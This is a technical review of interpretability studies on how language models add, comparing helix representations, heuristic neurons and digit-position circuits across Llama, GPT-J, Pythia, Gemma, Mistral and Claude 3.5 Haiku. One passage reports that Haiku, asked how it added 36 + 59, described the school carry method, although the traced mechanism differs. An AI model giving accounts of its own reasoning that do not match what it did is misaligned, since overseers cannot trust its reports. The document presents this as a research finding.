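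They also tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity they were examining. In 47 + 38, for instance, the last digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the operands, so an apparent shape for the answer could come from the operands. They removed the directions associated with related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape increased. It increased in only 19% of 1,330 cases, and never for a digit of the answer or a carry. A circle for the answer's last digit therefore does not prove that the model represents that digit separately. The model may still use the circle, since interventions on the other 81% of shapes affected the output about as often as interventions on the 19%.

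The last test removed directions and measured the effect on accuracy. The table shows the average drop in addition accuracy, in percentage points, across five layers and many quantities.

| Model | All directions found by the probe | Only the directions of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 21.5 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 2.0 |

Llama again depends least on the fitted shape, which is consistent with the weaker result for its a + b helix. But removing everything the probe found also had little effect on Llama. Llama may store the same information in several places, or recover it in later layers. These averages can't be compared with the effect of removing the 28 neurons, because they include early layers, where removing directions at the equals sign had almost no effect.

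### Numbers above 99

The patching experiments used only operands below 100 and single-token answers, and the helix may not extend unchanged beyond that range. In GPT-J, the component that rises steadily from 0 to 99 breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Cacioli found a comparable jump at 100 in the distances between Llama 3's number vectors.

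Adding longer numbers also involves carries between tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model's internal vectors clustered by the digit of the answer, and paths between neighbouring clusters followed the size of the incoming carry. This arrangement represents the carry explicitly, whereas adding 47 + 38 on the circle of period 100 doesn't require one.

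Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test Gemma 2 9B, but they say it must use additional algorithms because it has to combine separate digit tokens. To test for the helix in Gemma, researchers would first have to find where, if anywhere, the model combines digits such as 4 and 7 into a representation of 47.

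## Neuron studies and the bag-of-heuristics account

The helix describes the vectors that pass between a model's layers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons that read and write those vectors and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a model does arithmetic by combining many simple rules rather than following a single procedure, and each rule responds to one numerical pattern and raises the logits of answers that fit it. They call this a bag of heuristics and place it between memorizing sums and following an algorithm.

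Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B most closely and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The group that reported the helix studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models have multi-digit tokenizers, so the tokenizer cannot explain why the two groups disagree.

### Finding the neurons

The prompts consisted of a calculation and nothing else, such as "226-68=". They covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token. To find the components that matter, the experimenters used activation patching, replacing one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as 21+17. They measured the effect of each replacement as

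$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}} + \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}\right) - 1,$$

where p is the probability of the right answer and q the probability of the answer to the other prompt. The effect is zero if neither probability changes, and large when the replacement makes the other answer more likely or the right one less likely.

Arithmetic in Llama 3 8B depended on very few attention heads. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads were used in all four operations. They copied the first number, the operator and the second number, respectively, to the last position. The MLPs did most of the remaining computation. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position, from about layer 16 onward.

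To check that they had found enough of the model, Nikankin and colleagues kept the chosen components and fixed all the others at their average outputs. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{1 - NL(\emptyset)}.$$

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, c is the set of components they kept, and ∅ means they kept none. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations, with multiplication lowest at 0.90. A correct answer can have a logit close to the highest and still come second, so an average of 0.96 does not mean that the reduced model answered 96% of the prompts correctly.

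The study then tested individual neurons in the MLPs from layer 16 on. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45% of these were important for that operation alone.

### Types of rule

A neuron can be described by the inputs that make it fire and the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron fired for every pair of operands and converted its output vector into logits for the number tokens. Some neurons respond to a property of the result and directly raise the logits of answers with that property. Others respond to one operand, and their output vectors mostly carry information for later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers. The table gives the five types of rule, with an example of each from Llama 3 8B.

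| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | a difference between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result has a certain remainder | two addends that both leave 2 after division by 5 |
| Pattern | the digits fit a template | a sum with 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | a subtraction, where the neuron favours 0 |
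| Multi-result | the answer belongs to a small set (division only) | a quotient of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

To decide whether a neuron follows a rule, an algorithm compares all k prompts that fit the rule with the k prompts on which the neuron is most active. For rules about the result, it weights the neuron's activity by how much its output vector favours the correct answer. The neuron gets the rule's label if the two sets share at least 60% of their prompts. One neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the top neurons in Llama 3 8B received at least one.

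That threshold is much easier to reach for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to parity would still match the rule "the result is even" on about half the prompts, but it would match a particular remainder mod 13 on only about 8%. There are also many candidate rules, including 83 remainders for each operand and for the result. The 91% figure therefore shows that recognizable patterns are common, but an individual label can describe a neuron loosely. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by estimating the errors by hand, and acknowledge that people chose the categories.

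### Combining rules to get 158

The running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The prompt also matches rules about its operands, such as 226 being even and 68 ending in 8. Each neuron changes the logit of 158 only slightly.

A simplified calculation shows how such rough rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose four rules apply to the result, and each adds one unit to the logit of every number that satisfies it.

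| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Even | Remainder 3 mod 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 159 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter because their contributions add up in the residual stream. The real model uses many more neurons, with contributions of different sizes.

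The last step of the Clock algorithm similarly adds up several partial preferences, one for each circle, and the correct answer satisfies them all. The circles alone do not distinguish 158 from 58, so the model also needs some information about size. The accounts differ over what the neurons take as input and how the model computes the properties of the result from the operands.

### Removing the neurons for a rule

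If the labels are right, removing the neurons for a rule should mainly affect prompts that fit that rule. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero, then tested 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. It usually fell less on the others. The model still answered most of the fitting prompts correctly, which the researchers say is because some neurons do not fire on every prompt that fits their rule and because other rules still favour the right answer.

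In a second experiment, they worked out which rules each calculation fitted and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons labelled with rules that the calculation did not fit. The result held in all four models and was clearest in the two Llama models, especially the 70B version.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular calculations, but weaker evidence that the rules are independent of one another. If a group of neurons all read the same circular representation of a number, each could still respond to a different remainder, and removing the ones that respond to a remainder of 3 would mainly harm calculations with that remainder.

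### Errors and training

Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for wrong answers. A calculation might fit too few rules, or the neurons for its rules might not raise the correct answer's logit enough. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more associated neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts, which supports the second. They also argue that a genuine algorithm would not have such gaps. But the Clock algorithm also makes mistakes if its circles are noisy or if the model converts them into logits badly, so errors alone are not evidence for one account over the other.

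An analysis of Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training suggests that the rules develop gradually. It covered versions from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final one at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared progressively over training. At each intermediate stage, the neurons that kept their labels to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Removing 25 fitting neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced.

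However, the final version of Pythia answered just 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly on these prompts, and the removal experiment used only correct answers. The evidence about Pythia's development therefore mostly covers the minority of calculations it can do.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar combination of rough and exact rules in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute is made of 30 million units called features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The researchers then traced how the features affect one another on a single prompt.

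For 36 + 59, they found two pathways that run in parallel:

- The rough pathway has features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. These activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit pathway has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry, because the rough pathway uses the size of the full numbers. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

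The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model has memorized an entry in the addition table, but it can use it in calculations it has probably never seen.

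They selected this example. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute model only approximates the original. They traced 95 as a single output, which suggests that Haiku's tokenizer keeps at least two-digit numbers whole. If so, Haiku belongs with the multi-digit models.

### Symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only bare calculations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B use the same neurons when the calculation appears in a word problem or in Python code.

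For each operation and format, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those shared by all three formats. The relative overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the model's performance once they were drawn from about the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

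The models often solved a problem in one format and failed in another. Llama 3 8B answered 96.9% of multiplications correctly in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. For calculations that a model had solved in code or words but not in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

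The experiment shows that neurons in different formats represent the answer in a form that the rest of the model can use. The correction does not show how the neurons computed the answer, because the copied activity came from a run that had already computed it. Neurons that used the Clock algorithm could pass on a correct answer in the same way.

The evidence that each neuron follows the same rule across formats is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same types of label in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Most of the other shared neurons had overlapping but not identical sets of labels. The shared neurons matter in every format, but the rule that best describes a neuron often depends on the prompts.

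### Whether a "result mod 5" neuron reads a circle

A neuron that fires when the answer leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 could be a separate rule, but it could equally be computed from a circular representation of the answer. Suppose the residual stream represents the answer s on a circle of period 5. A neuron can compute cos(2π(s − 3)/5) as a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates and fire only if the sum is above 0.5, which happens only when the remainder is 3.

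| Remainder of s mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Does the neuron fire? | no | no | no | yes | no |

The classification algorithm would label this neuron "result ≡ 3 mod 5". Conversely, five neurons, one for each remainder, can produce a circle if each adds a vector that points to its remainder's position on the circle. A rule in the neurons and a circle in the residual stream can therefore be two descriptions of the same calculation.

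Measurements in GPT-J fit this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that their periodic formula described the more influential neurons better than the less influential ones. A neuron whose input varied mainly with one period also tended to raise and lower the logits with that period. Nikankin and colleagues' account is compatible with this reading too, since they regard Fourier features as one part of a larger mechanism and say that some heuristics rely on them.

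A neuron of this kind cannot be the first step in an addition, at least not in GPT-J or Pythia. Leaving normalization aside, a simple neuron that reads only the separate vectors for a and b has an input of the form u(a) + v(b), and

$$[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].$$

When a neuron's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two operands, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the neuron's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. The neuron therefore cannot fire for both of these sums of 5 without also firing for a sum of 4 or 6. A neuron that detects an exact remainder of the result must therefore take input that earlier neurons have already computed from both operands. The gated neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums, so this limit does not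 apply to them in the same form.

The two accounts disagree most about that earlier step. In the Clock algorithm, the model multiplies waves for a by waves for b, whereas in the heuristic account it could use something like Haiku's feature for 6 + 9. A complete table of such features would need 55 entries, one for each pair of last digits regardless of order.

### Neurons that do not fit the periodic description

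Naganna and colleagues counted each type of label among the shared neurons, which gives a rough idea of how many could be reading circles. Of the 2,304 labels for symbolic addition in Llama 3 8B, about 45% were digit patterns, 28% were remainders and 27% were ranges.

Patterns in the last one or two digits fit the helix well because they repeat every 10 or 100 numbers. For example, Nikankin and colleagues labelled one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3 8B as responding to sums with 6 as the tens digit. Its ten most favoured tokens all end in 63 or 64, and include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. This is expected of a neuron that reads the helix's circles, because numbers 100 apart have the same position on every circle.

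Ranges are harder to explain. A neuron that takes input from the circle of period 100 might fire between 150 and 180, but it would also fire between 50 and 80. Adding the linear part of the helix could suppress the unwanted range. Enough additional long waves could describe any range, because any pattern over a finite set of numbers is a sum of waves, so the periodic account is informative only if a few periods are enough.

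Some of the remainders do not fit the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 either. Nikankin and colleagues found a multiplication neuron that favours 585, 936, 546 and other multiples of 13, and a subtraction neuron that favours 192, 384 and 288, which they label as multiples of 8. Circles with those four periods determine a number's last two digits, but the last two digits do not determine its remainder after division by 8 or 13. One neuron in the first layer responds to numbers near 17 and near 170. These numbers are far apart in size and at different points on the circle of period 100, but they begin with the same digits.

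Neurons that respond to a single operand are less of a problem, because the formula for GPT-J's neurons includes separate terms for a and b. Single-operand labels seem to be more common in smaller models: they made up 18% of the addition labels in Llama 3 8B and 38% in Llama 3.2 1B.

Llama's gated neurons are another possible exception. Kantamneni and Tegmark noted that the neurons published for Llama 3 8B looked different from those they had found in GPT-J. However, the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama 3.1 8B respond periodically.

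The studies also tested the models under different conditions. GPT-J answered 23% of additions correctly when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt contained only the calculation. It answered 80.5% correctly in the helix study, which used only numbers below 100 and added an instruction to output only a number. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of calculations.

### How each side could reply

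One argument for the helix is that a list of rules doesn't explain why the neurons agree. Hundreds of neurons respond to remainders and digit patterns, and for a given sum they all have to favour the same number. A shared representation of a + b would explain this agreement, whereas training would have had to coordinate the neurons one by one if each had its own rule. The patching results support the shared representation, because in GPT-J a helix with only nine terms carries much of the information that the later layers use.

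A defender of heuristics can reply that the helix is only one of the inputs to the neurons, which do the calculation. Nobody has isolated the trigonometric step that the Clock algorithm requires. Even with 27 adjustable constants for each neuron, the fitted formula lost about a quarter of the performance. The helix also did worse than principal components on multiplication, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four operations.

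For additions below 100, the evidence favours the view that many of the neurons read circular representations of numbers. For multiplication, division and larger numbers, the heuristic account explains more of what researchers have observed. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may combine the Clock algorithm with other methods.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

An experimenter could test whether the remainder neurons depend on the circle by changing only the circle. Suppose a model is working on a sum that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Just before the layers that contain these neurons, the experimenter would move the sum's point on the period-5 circle to the position for remainder 3. If the neurons depend on the circle, those labelled 2 should stop firing and those labelled 3 should start. If they depend on other information about the operands, most should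 fire as before. Feucht and colleagues shifted the answers by moving a sum's position on such circles, but they did not test whether neurons with heuristic labels changed in this way.

Removing the neurons that respond most to 6 + 9 could help show whether a model uses a table or multiplies waves. If it uses a table, the removal should mainly affect sums with those last digits. If it multiplies waves, the damage should spread across many pairs of digits, because each neuron contributes to many of them. A table would explain the change in Haiku's answer from 1995 to 1998, but so would moving a point on a circle of period 10 from 5 to 8.

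*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) offers a template for such a comparison from a different task, deciding which of two quantities is larger. The researchers wrote down the competing explanations in advance, then measured how well each one predicted the models' answers and how well it held up under interventions on the internal vectors. The heuristic explanation did best. The researchers caution that heuristics and exact calculation can coexist in one model, so an experiment on addition might also find both.

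### What heuristics predict for single-digit models

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to single-digit tokenizers, because the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits. In Llama 3, the rules for the size of 158 and for its last digit must all act at once. Their account suggests that in Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time, these rules could act at different steps. A result between 100 and 199 is enough to determine the 1, and the 8 can be determined from the fact that the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8. Errors in the first digit should be most common when the result is close to a multiple of 100, because a rough estimate cannot distinguish 599 from 600.

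*The Lookahead Limitation* reports that when Gemma and Mistral are about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, a probe can recover that digit accurately but recovers the last one less than 24% of the time. In Llama 3, a probe can recover all three digits. The Gemma and Mistral result gives some support to the idea that these models start with a rough estimate, but it is also consistent with any other method that leaves the last digit until later.

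The classification algorithm would need changes to work on Gemma. Gemma has no token for 158, so no neuron's output vector can directly favour the numbers from 150 to 180. The experimenter would have to classify the neurons separately at each digit of the answer. Rules about an operand's size would also be possible only after the model had combined that operand's digits.

Nobody appears to have done this yet. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues classified only models with multi-digit tokenizers. The closest work on a single-digit model is *Modular Arithmetic*, in which Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons in Gemma 2 9B by the digit of the answer they affect. They see heuristics as only part of a more structured process.

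## Comparisons of single-digit and multi-digit models, with Gemma

Few researchers have run the same test on models with single-digit and multi-digit tokenizers. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues searched for digit-position circuits, their term for groups of MLP neurons that each set one digit of an answer. They studied three models with multi-digit tokenizers (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B) and one with a single-digit tokenizer (Gemma 2 9B). They concluded that these circuits exist regardless of how a model tokenizes numbers, but the evidence is good for the first three models and much weaker for Gemma.

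### Digit-position circuits in Llama 3 and OLMo 2

The prompts asked for sums and differences of three-digit numbers, with one solved example beforehand and no carries. Without carries, 347 + 231 separates into three small sums: 3 + 2, 4 + 3 and 7 + 1. Baeumel and colleagues gave each neuron a Fisher score for each digit position, which measures how well the neuron's activity distinguishes the small sums there. In its usual form, the score of neuron i is

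$$F_i = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_{i,c} - \mu_i)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_{i,c}^2},$$

where c is a small sum such as 7 + 1, $n_c$ is the number of prompts that contain it, $\mu_{i,c}$ and $\sigma_{i,c}^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those prompts, and $\mu_i$ is its mean over all prompts. A neuron scores high for the units if its activity is similar whenever the units are 7 + 1 and different when they are something else. It does not have to add anything. A neuron that responds only to the 7 in 347 can also score well.

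The circuits consisted of the neurons above a threshold in the layers after the operands had reached the last token, which start at layer 15 or 16 in Llama 3 8B. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in each of that model's layers belonged to one of the three addition circuits. Nikankin and colleagues had found that 1.5% of the neurons per layer were enough for arithmetic in the same model, so the circuits probably include many neurons that vary with the digits but contribute little to the answer.

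To test whether the circuits control the digits, the experimenters copied one circuit's activity from one prompt into another. Suppose the model is computing 123 + 456 = 579, but one circuit's neurons are set to the values they had for 123 + 562 = 685. Swapping the hundreds circuit should change the answer to 679, the tens circuit to 589, and the units circuit to 575. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the expected mixed answer rose and, in brackets, how often that answer replaced the original.

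| Model | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.56 (68.5%) | 22.76 (33%) | 30.93 (51%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.68 (33.5%) | 17.71 (15%) | 23.16 (24%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 37.37 (51.5%) | 42.57 (54%) | 27.81 (44%) |

These figures are for addition, with the best threshold for each circuit. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the circuit for one digit added no more than about 1.5 points to the probability of an answer with only a different digit changed, so the circuits are quite specific. OLMo 2's circuits are less specific, since swapping the units circuit also added 11.3 points to the probability of the answer with only the hundreds digit changed.

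The swaps also did some general damage. The hundreds swap in Llama 3 8B moved 77 points away from the original answer, about 25 of them to answers that did not combine digits from the two results.

A further experiment introduced a carry. The first prompt was 347 + 231 = 578 and the second was 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. After the units swap, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. The units circuit evidently sets its own digit without passing on the carry, which other parts of the model must handle. A circle of period 10 would behave the same way, because moving a point on it from 8 to 2 changes only the last digit. Digit-position circuits are therefore compatible with circular representations.

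### Heuristic neurons as parts of digit circuits

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe are fragments of these circuits. A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 could be responding to the units digit, since every such result ends in 4 or 9. A neuron that fires for results between 200 and 290 could be responding mainly to the hundreds digit.

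They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each circuit in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. One neuron in the units circuit responded to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999. In general, neurons responded to patterns in the digit position of their circuit.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The neurons with the highest scores for the units are by definition the ones that vary most with the units digits, so they would be expected to follow rules about units. The plots also showed each neuron's average activity for each pair of digits at one position, which hides patterns that span several positions. Some of the published heuristics involve such patterns. For example, whether a number falls between 150 and 180 depends on its hundreds and tens digits, and whether it is a multiple of 13 depends on all its digits. Baeumel and colleagues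 describe the analysis as preliminary, and it supports their interpretation more for parity and last-digit rules than for the other heuristics.

### The same method in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 9B answered 98.5% of the additions correctly, but its neurons were organized differently. The operands reached the last token only at layer 28. From that layer to the final one, the hundreds circuit took up 70 to 90% of the neurons per layer on average. A tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically, and no neuron qualified for a units circuit.

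This arrangement makes sense because the model only has to output the 5 of 578 at this step. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens circuit checks whether a carry will affect the hundreds digit. None of their prompts contained a carry, but a model has to add the tens digits to rule one out.

In Gemma, swapping the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the other prompt's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 points, far more than any swap did in Llama 3 or OLMo 2. This is weak evidence about circuits, because the swap replaced the values of most neurons in the layers that produce the digit with values from the other prompt's run. A random 80% of the neurons would include about 80% of the hundreds circuit and would probably have a similar effect. Baeumel and colleagues themselves call the intervention somewhat trivial and highly invasive.

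The experiment also could not show that the swap left other digits alone. In Llama 3, the hundreds swap is convincing because it changes 579 to 679 and leaves the 7 and the 9 intact. Gemma generates only one digit in this pass, so there is no second digit to compare.

The claim that digit-position circuits exist regardless of tokenizer therefore holds only loosely. Gemma has neurons sensitive to particular digit positions, but no one has shown that it has three separate groups working in parallel, as Llama 3 appears to. A more informative test would swap only the tens circuit between a prompt with a carry and one without. If that circuit detects carries, the hundreds digit should change by one. It would also help to repeat the search after Gemma has written the 5, when the tens circuit should dominate, with a brief units circuit beside it.

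### How far ahead the models look

Probes allow a more even comparison because they can test every model for the same information at the same point. *The Lookahead Limitation* applied linear probes to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B (the generation before Gemma 2) when the models were about to answer additions of two three-digit numbers. The probes were trained on 4,500 sums to predict each digit of the answer, then tested on 500 others.

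The probes recovered the units digit well in Llama 3, but in Gemma and Mistral their accuracy on it stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on the tens digit fell between that for the units and the hundreds. The low accuracy on units is consistent with the missing units circuit in Gemma 2, and Baeumel and colleagues later found the same contrast between small models that had to write their answers in different ways.

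The result also limits how closely Gemma and Mistral can resemble GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the whole sum at the last token. A linear probe can separate the ten points on the helix's circle of period 10, one for each units digit. Since the probes mostly failed on the units digit, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B cannot have a clean helix of that kind for the sum when they start to write it. They could still have one for each operand.

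*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that single-digit models predict carries with a one-digit lookahead. If the tens digits of the two operands add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is always one. The units digits affect this carry only when the tens digits add up to 9. In 147 + 255 = 402, for example, a model that uses only the hundreds and tens digits cannot determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

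Gemma and Mistral do fail in this way. On five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carry pattern, they struggled with the two sets in which the tens digits added up to 9 and did well on the other three. The researchers calculate that a one-digit lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They measured similar accuracies of 97.1% and 98.0% for Gemma, without and with a solved example, and 94.6% and 97.5% for Mistral. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so a one-digit lookahead should be right only about 95% of the time. Three of the four measured accuracies are higher than that, which suggests that the models get at least a little information about the units, a possibility the probe results don't rule out.

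Gemma 2's mistakes are consistent with this. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about 320,000 sums below 1000. It got 3,329 wrong. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, while only about 16% had the wrong units digit. The first digit the model has to write is the hardest for it.

### Digits and values at a number's last token

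These results concern the answer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, by Levy and Geva, compares how models represent a number they have just read. Levy and Geva probed Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B because their tokenizers differ. They gave each model the numbers up to 2000, one at a time, and took the vector at each number's last token. For each digit, a probe projected this vector onto a plane and decoded the digit from the angle, with 0 at 0°, 1 at 36°, 2 at 72° and so on.

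The probes got every digit of an unseen number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers. In Mistral's best layer, they made no mistakes. When Levy and Geva repeated the test with digits in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Base 5 did better than most, presumably because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. Probes that treated the whole number as one point on a circle of 2000 were right less than 1% of the time.

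The two scores are evidence of different things, even though they appear to be the closest agreement between a single-digit and a multi-digit model in the literature. Llama 3 had to learn which digits the token 347 contains, whereas Mistral receives them separately. The probe can therefore succeed at Mistral's 7 if attention has only copied the 3 and the 4 to that position, without combining them into a representation of 347.

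The success of a circular probe is also weak evidence of a circle, because some linear projection will place the ten vectors for the digits 0 to 9 on a circle in the right order even if they point in unrelated directions. Levy and Geva have independent support for circles in Llama 3, where a plot of the directions of greatest variation in layer 2 shows the numbers along two arcs.

Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the digit representations in only one model, Llama 3. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the vector's two components in the probe's plane, which should move a digit to the opposite side of its circle. A 7 in the tens place would become a 2, making the answer 325. The model gave the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and a number close to it about half the time. To get this effect, they had to enlarge the reversed components by a factor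 of 19. A comparable intervention along a straight line produced the intended number in less than 1% of cases. The digit components therefore affect Llama 3's output, though the model seems to have other sources of the same information.

Llama 3 also tends to make mistakes in individual digits. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if the difference was in the units and 8% if it was in the hundreds, although numbers that differ by hundreds should be much easier to compare by size.

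Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) describe number representations differently in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, but they did not compare single-digit and multi-digit models. They used only Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all have single-digit tokenizers. They trained linear probes at the last digit of two- to ten-digit numbers to predict each number's logarithm. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values in every layer.

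Most of that correlation could come from the length of the numbers. The data contained equally many numbers of each length, and in such a sample, length alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave numbers of the same length nearly the same value. By layer 10 it was much more accurate, so the later layers contain information about size beyond length. But in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the number. The probes show that single-digit models encode approximate magnitude, as multi-digit models do, but they do not rule out that single-digit models also encode the individual digits.

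Zhu and colleagues also found where Mistral stores the digits it uses. While the model was computing 5678 + 1234, they replaced the layer 8 vector at one digit of 5678 with the vector from the same position in 9999.

| Digit position replaced | Model's answer | Number it implies |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6912 | 5678 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 |

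The last row is the most important. The replacement vector came from the end of 9999, and a probe could read the value 9999 from it, yet the model changed only the units digit. For this sum, at this layer, Mistral took each digit from its own position and did not use the last position's information about the others. In GPT-J, by contrast, the vector at a number's single token contains all the information needed for the addition. A single-digit model may therefore represent a whole number well at its last digit without using that representation to add.

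### Where numbers gain a digit

A comparison of number vectors can also go wrong if it mixes numbers with different digit counts. Cacioli found that distances between number vectors jump at 10 and 100. The study tested six models from five families. The table shows how much adding a fixed jump to a logarithmic scale improves rank correlation, averaged across the middle and later layers.

| Model | Tokenizer | Jump at 10 | Jump at 100 |
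|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | multi-digit | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | multi-digit | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Mistral 7B | single-digit | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | single-digit | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | single-digit | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | single-digit | 0.087 | 0.476 |

As a control, Cacioli added a jump at 15, where the way people write numbers doesn't change, and the fit got worse in all six models. A jump at 150 improved the fit by at most 0.042.

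Llama 3's token count does not change at 10 or at 100. It has the smallest jump at 10, but at 100 both of its versions have a larger jump than Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 partly to an increase in token count for all the tokenizers, but Llama 3 has no such increase. The tokenizer therefore seems to have at most a modest influence on the size of the jump.

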